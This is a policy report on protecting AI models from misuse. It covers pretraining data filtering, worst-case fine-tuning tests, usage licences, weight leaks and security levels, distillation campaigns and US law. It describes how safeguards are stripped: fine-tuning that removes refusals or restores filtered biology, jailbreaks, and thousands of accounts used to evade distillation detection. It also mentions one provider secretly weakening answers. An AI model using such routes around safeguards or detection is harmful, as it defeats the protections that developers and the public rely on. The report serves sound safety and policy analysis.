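Users can't prompt a model to reveal something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) builds on other researchers' observation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. The team tried to prevent those abilities from forming by filtering the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

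The filter sets aside any document that contains at least two words associated with dangerous biology. A small AI classifier can then read those documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, about 8% of the documents. Much of that was harmless, but the model showed no measurable loss of ability outside the targeted field.

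O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They used exam questions on related but harmless biology instead of testing whether the models could help make a weapon. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, without a list of options to compare.

The team then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens (fragments of text) about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid the suppression but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

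How strong that protection looks depends on whether the attack is measured in steps, tokens or dollars. Its ten thousand steps used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining, which used 550 billion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100. One run took nearly ten hours on a high-end chip, or about $50 at five dollars an hour.

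Maiwald and colleagues found a similar cost in their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter viral proteins out of the training data. The researchers trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones.

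Both estimates leave out the attacker's harder problems of finding suitable data and knowing how to train a model. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people can currently do neither. Filtering is therefore a real obstacle for novices, though a laboratory or government could overcome it at little expense. Since the worry about biological weapons is largely about what novices could do with help, filtering may still be worthwhile until someone with the skill fine-tunes the model and posts the result for everyone else.

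Researchers disagree about whether filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to recover from their best filter as from a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training. But relative to pretraining effort, recovery took less fine-tuning as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models. All these models are far smaller than frontier models, so neither trend is strong evidence about a frontier-sized open release.

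The most promising recent result is in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also used medical knowledge as the unwanted subject. It combined data filtering with training the model, at intervals during pretraining, to get worse at that subject. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to make the model perform as well as an unfiltered one. If the same multiple applied to the $50 attack, which nobody has shown, the attack would cost about $1,000. That would discourage some people, but probably not an organised group.

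Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a web search would, the models used it well. Adding a method that disrupts a model's processing of the subject prevented this, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They point out that the harm is limited because anyone who can find the passage could read it themselves. They also expected that teaching models false biology would add protection, but it often made the filtered models score higher on the dangerous questions.

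Casper and colleagues think the method can keep a model ignorant of a whole scientific field but doesn't make it more likely to refuse requests or less likely to be abusive. They leave open whether it could work against hacking.

Filtering training data may help hosted models as much as open ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could host a filtered model and let trusted users connect it to a database of the removed material. The knowledge wouldn't be in the weights, so a jailbreak couldn't extract it. This would be harder to bypass than tiered access that uses one model with different classifiers for different users, at least where the dangerous part is knowledge rather than skill.

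### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that can't rely on a model's safeguards can test the model without them before deciding whether to release it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the leading developers of open-weight models had run rigorous tests of this kind.

OpenAI did so the next month, before releasing the gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff, good data and perhaps millions of dollars of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They first trained it to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% with little loss of ability. They then trained one version, which had a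 web browser, to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

OpenAI's threshold for concern was the level it calls "High", which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team used o3 for comparison, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that level.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. In hacking, it stayed behind o3 throughout, and on simulated networks every model scored zero unless it had hints. The original model had never refused a request in the hacking tests, so its refusals had offered no protection in that field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports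 that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded the model did not reach High in either field.

The experiment also tested a weak form of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half, but the model still did as well on biology as expected from its general ability. Halving the material seems to achieve little, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject.

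This way of judging a release is sound because it assumes that usage policies, refusals and monitoring won't stop someone who has downloaded the model. But the result depends on how strong the test attack is, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons why theirs may have fallen short. Their training data was small, their tools were simple, and they didn't put back the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers also have years to improve on a one-time test, and the developer can't recall the model if they succeed. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, although publishing the method lets others repeat the test.

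OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little, because some open-weight model already scored at or near it on most biology tests. OpenAI hadn't given those rival models the same hostile fine-tuning, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The reasoning is fair for a single release, but every developer can use it in turn. If each new open model scores three points higher than the best existing one, ten releases add 30 points, though each step looks small. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

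gpt-oss passed the test because it wasn't very dangerous. The test would probably rule out publishing the weights of GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities OpenAI rates Critical. For less clear cases, Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer host the model for a while and watch how people use it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

### What happens to the licence

Developers who publish weights can still attach a licence that forbids certain uses. The most common kind, the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), forbids behaviours such as discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

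These licences spread quickly and then seem to have lost ground. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that 0.54% of the model pages on Hugging Face used one common version in September 2022. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports that by January 2024, RAIL licences covered 24.0% of the 174,163 pages that had any licence. Many of these were image models, because Stable Diffusion used a licence of this kind. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) puts the share at 12.1%, against 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. The counts may not be fully comparable, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But several prominent model families, including Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi, came with open-source licences that don't list forbidden uses.

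When a model's licence does include use restrictions, they often get lost in later versions. People constantly build new models from existing ones and upload them under a licence they choose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced which models were built from which among two million on Hugging Face, and found that licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive. The restrictive licences were mostly those for Llama and Gemma and the RAIL family, which contain most of the use restrictions that developers write.

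The losses are greater when a programmer builds a model into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed licences into projects on GitHub, where programmers share code, and measured how often each kind of term survived the move:

| Kind of term in the model's licence | Share of cases in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on particular uses | 0.4% |
| Duty to share derived works on the same terms | 1.7% |
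| No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Copyleft, the traditional software licences that require derived code to stay open | 25.3% |

Copyleft terms survived about 60 times as often as use restrictions, but still disappeared in three cases out of four. Programmers have worked with copyleft for decades, and companies employ people to check for it. Lists of forbidden uses are newer and vary between models, so many programmers probably copy a model into a project without reading its terms.

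A missing clause doesn't mean that anyone has broken it. A recipe app that drops Llama's list of forbidden uses is unlikely to be used for any of them. But the 0.4% figure shows that people further down the chain will almost never learn of the restrictions from the software they use. The restrictions may still bind them legally, but can't do much to change their behaviour if they have never seen them.

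The sites that host models have some power to enforce licences. Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, and its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence as the reason. Taking down a page stops new downloads from that page, but doesn't affect copies people already have.

The best-known breach involves Llama, which Meta's policy barred from military and warfare uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutions under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama 2. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence gathering and operational decisions. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could do little more because the researchers had the weights.

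The case came to light because the researchers published a paper, but they didn't say whether the military had put ChatBIT into service. A 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 was not a powerful weapon in any event. The case is good evidence that the policy didn't stop a user it plainly covered, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because an army that wanted to keep such a tool secret wouldn't publish a paper about it.

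A few days later Meta said that American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, could use Llama after all. The ban had probably had some effect on these organisations, since they had needed Meta's permission or at least thought it worth having. It restrained companies with lawyers, government contracts and a reputation in the United States, but not the researchers in China, who used the model without asking.

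## Leaked weights and copying a model through its outputs

Meta published Llama 2 deliberately, but its predecessor, LLaMA, leaked. In February 2023 the company offered LLaMA to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them.

Mistral, a French developer, also had a model leaked in January 2024. An anonymous user put an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, and people who tried it thought it came close to GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

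Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but it couldn't remove the copies on people's own computers or control who had access to LLaMA. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for public download. Mistral's leaked copy carried a hidden mark, which can help a company identify which customer a leak came from but doesn't restrict how anyone uses the file. Mensch only suggested that whoever posted the model might credit Mistral. He had little reason to worry because the model was old and Mistral published the weights of other models.

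RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites both leaks and treats at least one, possibly both, as the permanent loss of a model that was among the best of its day. In Mistral's case, and probably in Meta's, the leak came from someone authorised to hold a copy. The people who got into Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor also exploited trusted access, but they could use the model only while Anthropic's servers processed their requests.

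### What it takes to protect the weights

Someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. RAND quotes an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $10,000 buys about two billion tokens of output without monitoring or classifiers. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

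RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights or help somebody steal them. These include attacking unpatched software, bribing or blackmailing staff, and plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. The researchers also defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
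|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
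| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept off any network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

Protecting a model well against one kind of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another. A company may have excellent software security and still lose its model through a forgotten copy on a badly guarded server.

The hardware limit at SL4 takes advantage of the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the hardware lets out at most *r* bytes a second, then copying them takes at least

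$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the company limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, and the company would have that long to notice. These numbers are hypothetical, and a popular service may need a higher limit to answer its customers. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some thought it would be very useful and barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and disruptive.

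They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for that level, is only in its first revision.

The leading developers don't appear to be close. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify the report. However, Mehta's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* cites a named expert, Brianna Rosen, who thinks neither company fully meets SL3. Mehta also notes that Anthropic,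 in its August risk report, conceded gaps in its security against sophisticated insiders and state hackers.

Neither company's reply contradicts this. According to the Greek outlet Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, Anthropic accepts that it must invest more against advanced state threats and sees the problem as one for both government and industry. OpenAI says it has many layers of protection, some using AI, but does not claim they would stop a state. Tighter security would also slow the companies, which are racing each other, by restricting how their researchers handle sensitive data.

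There is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's frontier weights from 2025 or 2026, but one could have gone undetected or unreported. RAND notes that most hacking campaigns by states and similar groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep quiet and use it. But a theft by criminals who wanted to sell the weights would probably have come to light, as LLaMA's leak did within days.

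Securing the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training techniques are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on a few of them in a short conversation. A rival who learned them would still have to pay for the computing power to train a model.

### Learning from another model's answers

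RAND's list of attacks also includes distillation, in which the copier never touches the weights. The copier sends the stronger model a large number of prompts and records the answers. It then trains its own model to give similar answers. If the prompts are $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the recorded answers are $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it adjusts its model's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

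where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that its model gives to answer $y_i$ after seeing prompt $x_i$. The sum gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to answer as the stronger one did. Developers do this routinely with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The copier learns only from what the stronger model writes, so it tries to make the model write more. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gave the copier worked examples as well as answers. Other prompts made Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. The copier can use these grades, along with tasks written by Claude, in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for good attempts.

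### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms and regional restrictions. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and bland answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
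| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and using software tools | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating software tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the traffic, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

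The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. RAND recommends limiting how much anyone can ask a model with one set of credentials, but a company with enough accounts can stay below any limit that honest customers would tolerate. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,000 exchanges each. It used several types of account, which made the connection between them harder to spot.

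The companies gained access to Claude through the kind of reseller that also serves individual customers in China. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. A typical prompt, according to Anthropic, was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data. Such a prompt looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic noticed tens of thousands of near-copies arriving from hundreds of accounts.

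OpenAI made similar allegations that month in a letter to members of the House China Select Committee. It said it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to copy its models and those of other American developers (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, issued a White House memo accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI models. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* quotes his claim that they used jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no companies. The government promised to share information with American developers, work with them on defences and look into ways of holding the copiers accountable.

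In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and check the quality of the answers in case the provider has started to degrade them.

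According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* (2026), US agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic launched Fable 5, its strongest public model, in June with a classifier to detect distillation attempts and 30-day log retention. If the agencies are right, a well-organised company extracted useful data despite both safeguards within about three months.

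### The replies, and how much copying contributes

Most of the public denials came from the Chinese government. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the April claims groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry (AP, 2026). The embassy in Washington objected to the "unjustified suppression of Chinese companies". AP's report has no reply from the accused companies. After the September advisory, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the dispute reflects American unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

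These replies don't address Anthropic's evidence, such as the metadata that it says led to named researchers. But Anthropic described that evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The campaigns probably weren't invented, since several American companies reported similar activity and the government supported their claims. It is much less clear how much the copied data helped.

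The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), written a few months earlier by a supporter of sanctions, argues more cautiously that the scale and persistence of the campaigns show they were valuable, but that the public record doesn't show how central distillation was to any one company. Until then, the debate had depended on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied.

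Those companies have a stake in the answer. Anthropic supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and the rapid progress of Chinese models looks like evidence that the restrictions don't work. Anthropic argues that the progress depends "in significant part" on copying American models, and that the restrictions are still worthwhile because copying on this scale also takes advanced chips. That could well be true, but it is also the explanation that best supports Anthropic's position.

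The amount of data doesn't settle the question. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 300 million tokens. That is too little to pretrain a model, since even a small one can take hundreds of billions. But a little well-chosen data can add a lot to a model that already has broad knowledge, as the cheap fine-tuning that restores filtered subjects suggests. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do.

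American companies also train on other developers' outputs. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for a model of its own. An open model's licence may allow this, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to access models they were barred from using. Still, a ban in the terms of service is evidently not enough to stop American developers from training on each other's outputs.

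### What the developer can still do afterwards

A weight leak exposes the whole model, including abilities the company never offered to the public. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would also get the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, because the two share one underlying model and the classifiers would stay on Anthropic's servers.

A distiller can train only on what the hosted model will write, so if the classifiers block an answer about making a pathogen more dangerous, that answer can't become training data. The safeguards therefore protect against copying as well as direct misuse, unless someone gets past them, and Kratsios says the campaigns used jailbreaks. They protect less well against hacking, since Anthropic's customers can ask for help with code and a model that becomes much better at programming will probably get better at finding flaws too. Kratsios also conceded that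 the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

Anthropic warns that copies trained on a model's outputs are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Whoever trains the copy chooses which answers to use and can leave out the refusals. The usage policy and everything built to enforce it are then lost, as they are when weights leak.

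Distillation takes time and leaves traces. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies advise providers to look for accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A provider can then ban the accounts, and a copier that wants the next model's abilities has to start again. MiniMax's change of target shows how much it valued continued access.

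The agencies also suggest spoiling the data, which would make it less useful to copiers even if the provider never finds every account. A provider could give suspected copiers shorter reasoning, vary the style of its answers or quietly send their requests to a weaker model. Once it has confirmed the copying, it could alter the answers without telling the copier. But in June Anthropic had to apologise for secretly weakening Fable 5's answers to AI researchers, and a provider that misidentifies a copier would be doing the same to an honest customer. The risk is higher with resellers, whose accounts mix ordinary programmers' requests with the copier's.

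Some copying leaves no unusual pattern. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. The buyer can't choose the questions, so the data is less focused, but the provider sees only normal customers doing normal work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AP that separating even direct campaigns from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought developers could do better by sharing information. They have started to, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited how much they share.

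Detecting a campaign also doesn't undo what the copier's model has already learned. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and MiniMax released it anyway. If the copier publishes its model's weights, the loss becomes as permanent as the LLaMA leak, though smaller. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is open-weight, so whatever it learned from Fable is already on other people's computers, and banning Moonshot's accounts won't remove it.

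## Whether courts and governments can make the terms bind

If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax broke both its ban on training rival models and its ban on use from China. Public reports of the copying campaigns describe account closures, accusations and government warnings, but no lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley suggest why a developer might hesitate to sue, in an argument about US law that starts with what the developer owns.

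### What the developer owns

In the United States, a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, including people who never agreed to any terms. A licence grants permission and can attach conditions to it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open-source software licence as such conditions, so a user who ignored them could be liable for infringement. Open licences depend on the threat of an infringement suit, which works only if the licensor has a copyright.

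Henderson and Lemley think developers have almost no copyright in what their models write. US copyright requires a human author, and in 2023 guidance the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. A person who asks for a poem chooses its subject but not its words. If anyone owns part of the result, it is probably a user who edited it heavily. Anthropic's terms also assign its rights, "if any", in Claude's answers to the customer.

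Henderson and Lemley think developers probably have no copyright in the weights either. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the weights' values. US law also denies copyright to procedures and methods of operation, and weights mainly tell a computer how to turn an input into an output. The best counterargument is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that nobody reads. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. McCabe (2026) agrees in *Shadow Derivatives* that weights fall outside copyright because they are functional, and considers this a deliberate choice by lawmakers rather than a gap in the law.

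A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. That would be difficult in the United States, which has no separate database right and requires some creativity in selecting the material. Scraping everything available doesn't qualify. The European Union does have a database right, so the argument might go further there, though it isn't obvious that weights count as a database.

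A developer could also train a model to memorise a text the developer owns, then claim that anyone who copies the model copies the text. But making that claim would help the authors and publishers suing AI companies, who already argue that models contain copies of their work.

The software that runs a model is easier to protect, but it matters little, because users can run the same weights with other software.

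If this analysis is right, threatening to terminate a licence like Llama's has little force, because users don't need the permission it grants. After LLaMA leaked, Meta sent takedown requests under US copyright law, but it gave up once the model had spread and recipients had begun to contest the requests.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

A developer without a copyright can still sue for breach of contract. US courts generally enforce online terms if the user clicked to accept them. They don't enforce terms that are only posted on a website, and their rulings are less predictable when a notice beside the login button says that using the service means accepting the terms. New Claude users must accept its terms, as must anyone downloading Llama from its official pages. Many copies of open models elsewhere can be downloaded without agreeing to any terms.

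Even a properly accepted term may be unenforceable, because section 301 of the US Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. To decide whether a claim is preempted, courts usually ask whether it contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

Federal appeals courts disagree about when a contract passes that test. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a term that barred commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas a copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow this reasoning, under which copyright law almost never displaces a contract.

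In 2022 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of taking its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying, so copyright law preempted the claim. The claim failed even though Genius didn't own the lyrics and so had no copyright to sue under. As Henderson and Lemley read the law, preemption exists partly to stop people from using contracts to restrict what copyright leaves free to use.

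A federal judge in California, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, and X sued over its terms of use. Alsup held that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system" over posts that belonged to its users. He asked whether the contract claim obstructed the purposes of copyright law, which is a broader question than whether the contract right is equivalent to copyright.

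Henderson and Lemley expect different usage terms to fare differently in US courts:

| Term | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train a competing model on the answers | Most likely to fail | It controls copying of material the developer doesn't own, and it restricts competition |
| Do not use the model commercially | Depends on the court | Courts that follow *ProCD* would probably enforce it, but the reasoning in the Genius case could defeat it |
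| Do not use the model for specified harmful purposes | Best chance, especially if the term is narrow | It concerns the purpose of the use, and courts have policy reasons to support it |

In one hypothetical, a group runs a disinformation campaign through ChatGPT by copying social media posts into the model and pasting its replies back online. OpenAI sues for breach of contract. Although the campaign involves copying, OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its business. The claim might survive copyright preemption on that basis, but a court that followed Judge Alsup closely could still reject it.

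The word "mirage" in Henderson and Lemley's title therefore suits the ban on distillation better than the bans that matter most for safety, such as a rule against using a model to attack a power grid, which does not resemble a copyright. Even for distillation, the campaigns of 2026 would give the developer a stronger case than the one their paper mostly discusses, because the copiers allegedly opened thousands of accounts under false identities. A court might treat that deception as the extra element, or it might treat it as a detail of the copying.

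Negotiated contracts are more likely to be enforceable than click-through terms. Judge Alsup distinguished the terms before him, which a company had imposed on hundreds of millions of users, from an agreement between two sophisticated parties. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google are between sophisticated parties. Contracts between companies like these are probably the most clearly enforceable, and the main difficulty in enforcing a usage policy between them is discovering the breach.

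### Whom a contract reaches and what a breach costs

A contract binds only the people who made it. If a customer posts Claude's answers online and a rival trains on them, the rival hasn't broken any promise to Anthropic. The same is true of a company that buys logs of other people's conversations, unless it helped to arrange the breach. Even a claim against the seller of the logs may be weak, because developers generally let users share what the model writes. An individual seller also couldn't pay much in damages.

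US courts normally award contract damages to make up for a loss, which can be hard to show. In the Bright Data case, X couldn't show that scraping posts it didn't own had injured it. Developers disclaim ownership of their models' answers too.

Take MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens and Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens, both invented figures, the traffic would have been worth

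$$13{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{\$25}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$650{,}000$$

MiniMax or its resellers presumably paid for some of this, so the unpaid fees would be less. Anthropic's real loss would be the customers who chose MiniMax's improved model over Claude. But to recover that loss, it would have to ask a court to compensate it for competition, and the terms restricting competition are the ones judges are least likely to enforce.

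When misuse harms other people, such as the victim of a phishing email, the victim loses money, while the developer loses some reputation and has to pay for an investigation. A court could order the user to stop, but the developer of a hosted model can already close the account. An order would be much more useful against someone who holds the weights, but the developer's legal position is weakest in that case.

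Developers also have a reason not to want a strong precedent for enforcing terms of use. They train models on material from websites whose own terms often forbid it, and they defend this in US courts as fair use. A ruling that website terms are enforceable could help those websites sue them. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this is why Google had not sued the companies reported to be scraping YouTube.

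A term that would fail in court can still change behaviour. A business may comply to avoid an expensive lawsuit that it would probably win, and research on US consumers suggests that people feel bound by contracts the law wouldn't enforce. The same effect can deter people doing legitimate work. Llama 3.2's policy forbade users from deliberately removing its safety measures and made no exception for safety researchers. A university's lawyers might take that clause seriously even though a criminal would ignore it.

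### The lawsuits so far

The test case still appeared to be missing in 2026, when McCabe, a lawyer who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts at IBM, Accenture and Genpact, wrote that courts had not yet examined the provisions in question. He worries about the opposite of what Henderson and Lemley predict. He argues that AI vendors already use contracts to get much of the control that copyright denies them, especially over what a system learns from its customers. He asks courts to look harder at such terms before enforcing them, which implies that he thinks they might otherwise enforce them routinely.

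Some disputes may never produce a public ruling. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools available in the United States and found that 51% required arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Many of those clauses exempted intellectual property disputes, so a developer could still take a copyright claim to court, while a dispute over ordinary misuse could end in private.

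US computer misuse law offers another way to enforce the terms, but mostly against people who break in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in exchange for money hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who asks Claude for something the policy bans is breaking a rule but not hacking. Henderson and Lemley don't think a jailbreak changes this, since the user only asks questions in a way that gets an answer.

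Other laws have similar gaps. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but the US Copyright Office's position is that the ban doesn't cover getting round a model's guardrails. California's highest court requires actual harm to a computer before its owner can sue for trespass. In November 2024 a court let X pursue a revised trespass claim that alleged scraping had caused server failures, but a few thousand ordinary-looking requests wouldn't cause such failures.

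Stolen access is a much better basis for a lawsuit. In December 2024 Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia over abuse of AI services on its Azure cloud. It alleged that a group based abroad had collected customers' login credentials from public websites, used them to get into Azure, and sold that access with instructions for making harmful images. The court let Microsoft seize a website at the centre of the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

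Microsoft went to court over the misuse of a hosted model and quickly got a useful order. But the group had allegedly used stolen keys, which would be unlawful regardless of Microsoft's usage policy. The case is consistent with Henderson and Lemley's expectation that claims against people who bypass a login would do better. It suggests that the law can help against thieves who take credentials from business customers, but it offers little evidence about customers who use their own accounts for a forbidden purpose.

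### Criminal law and export controls

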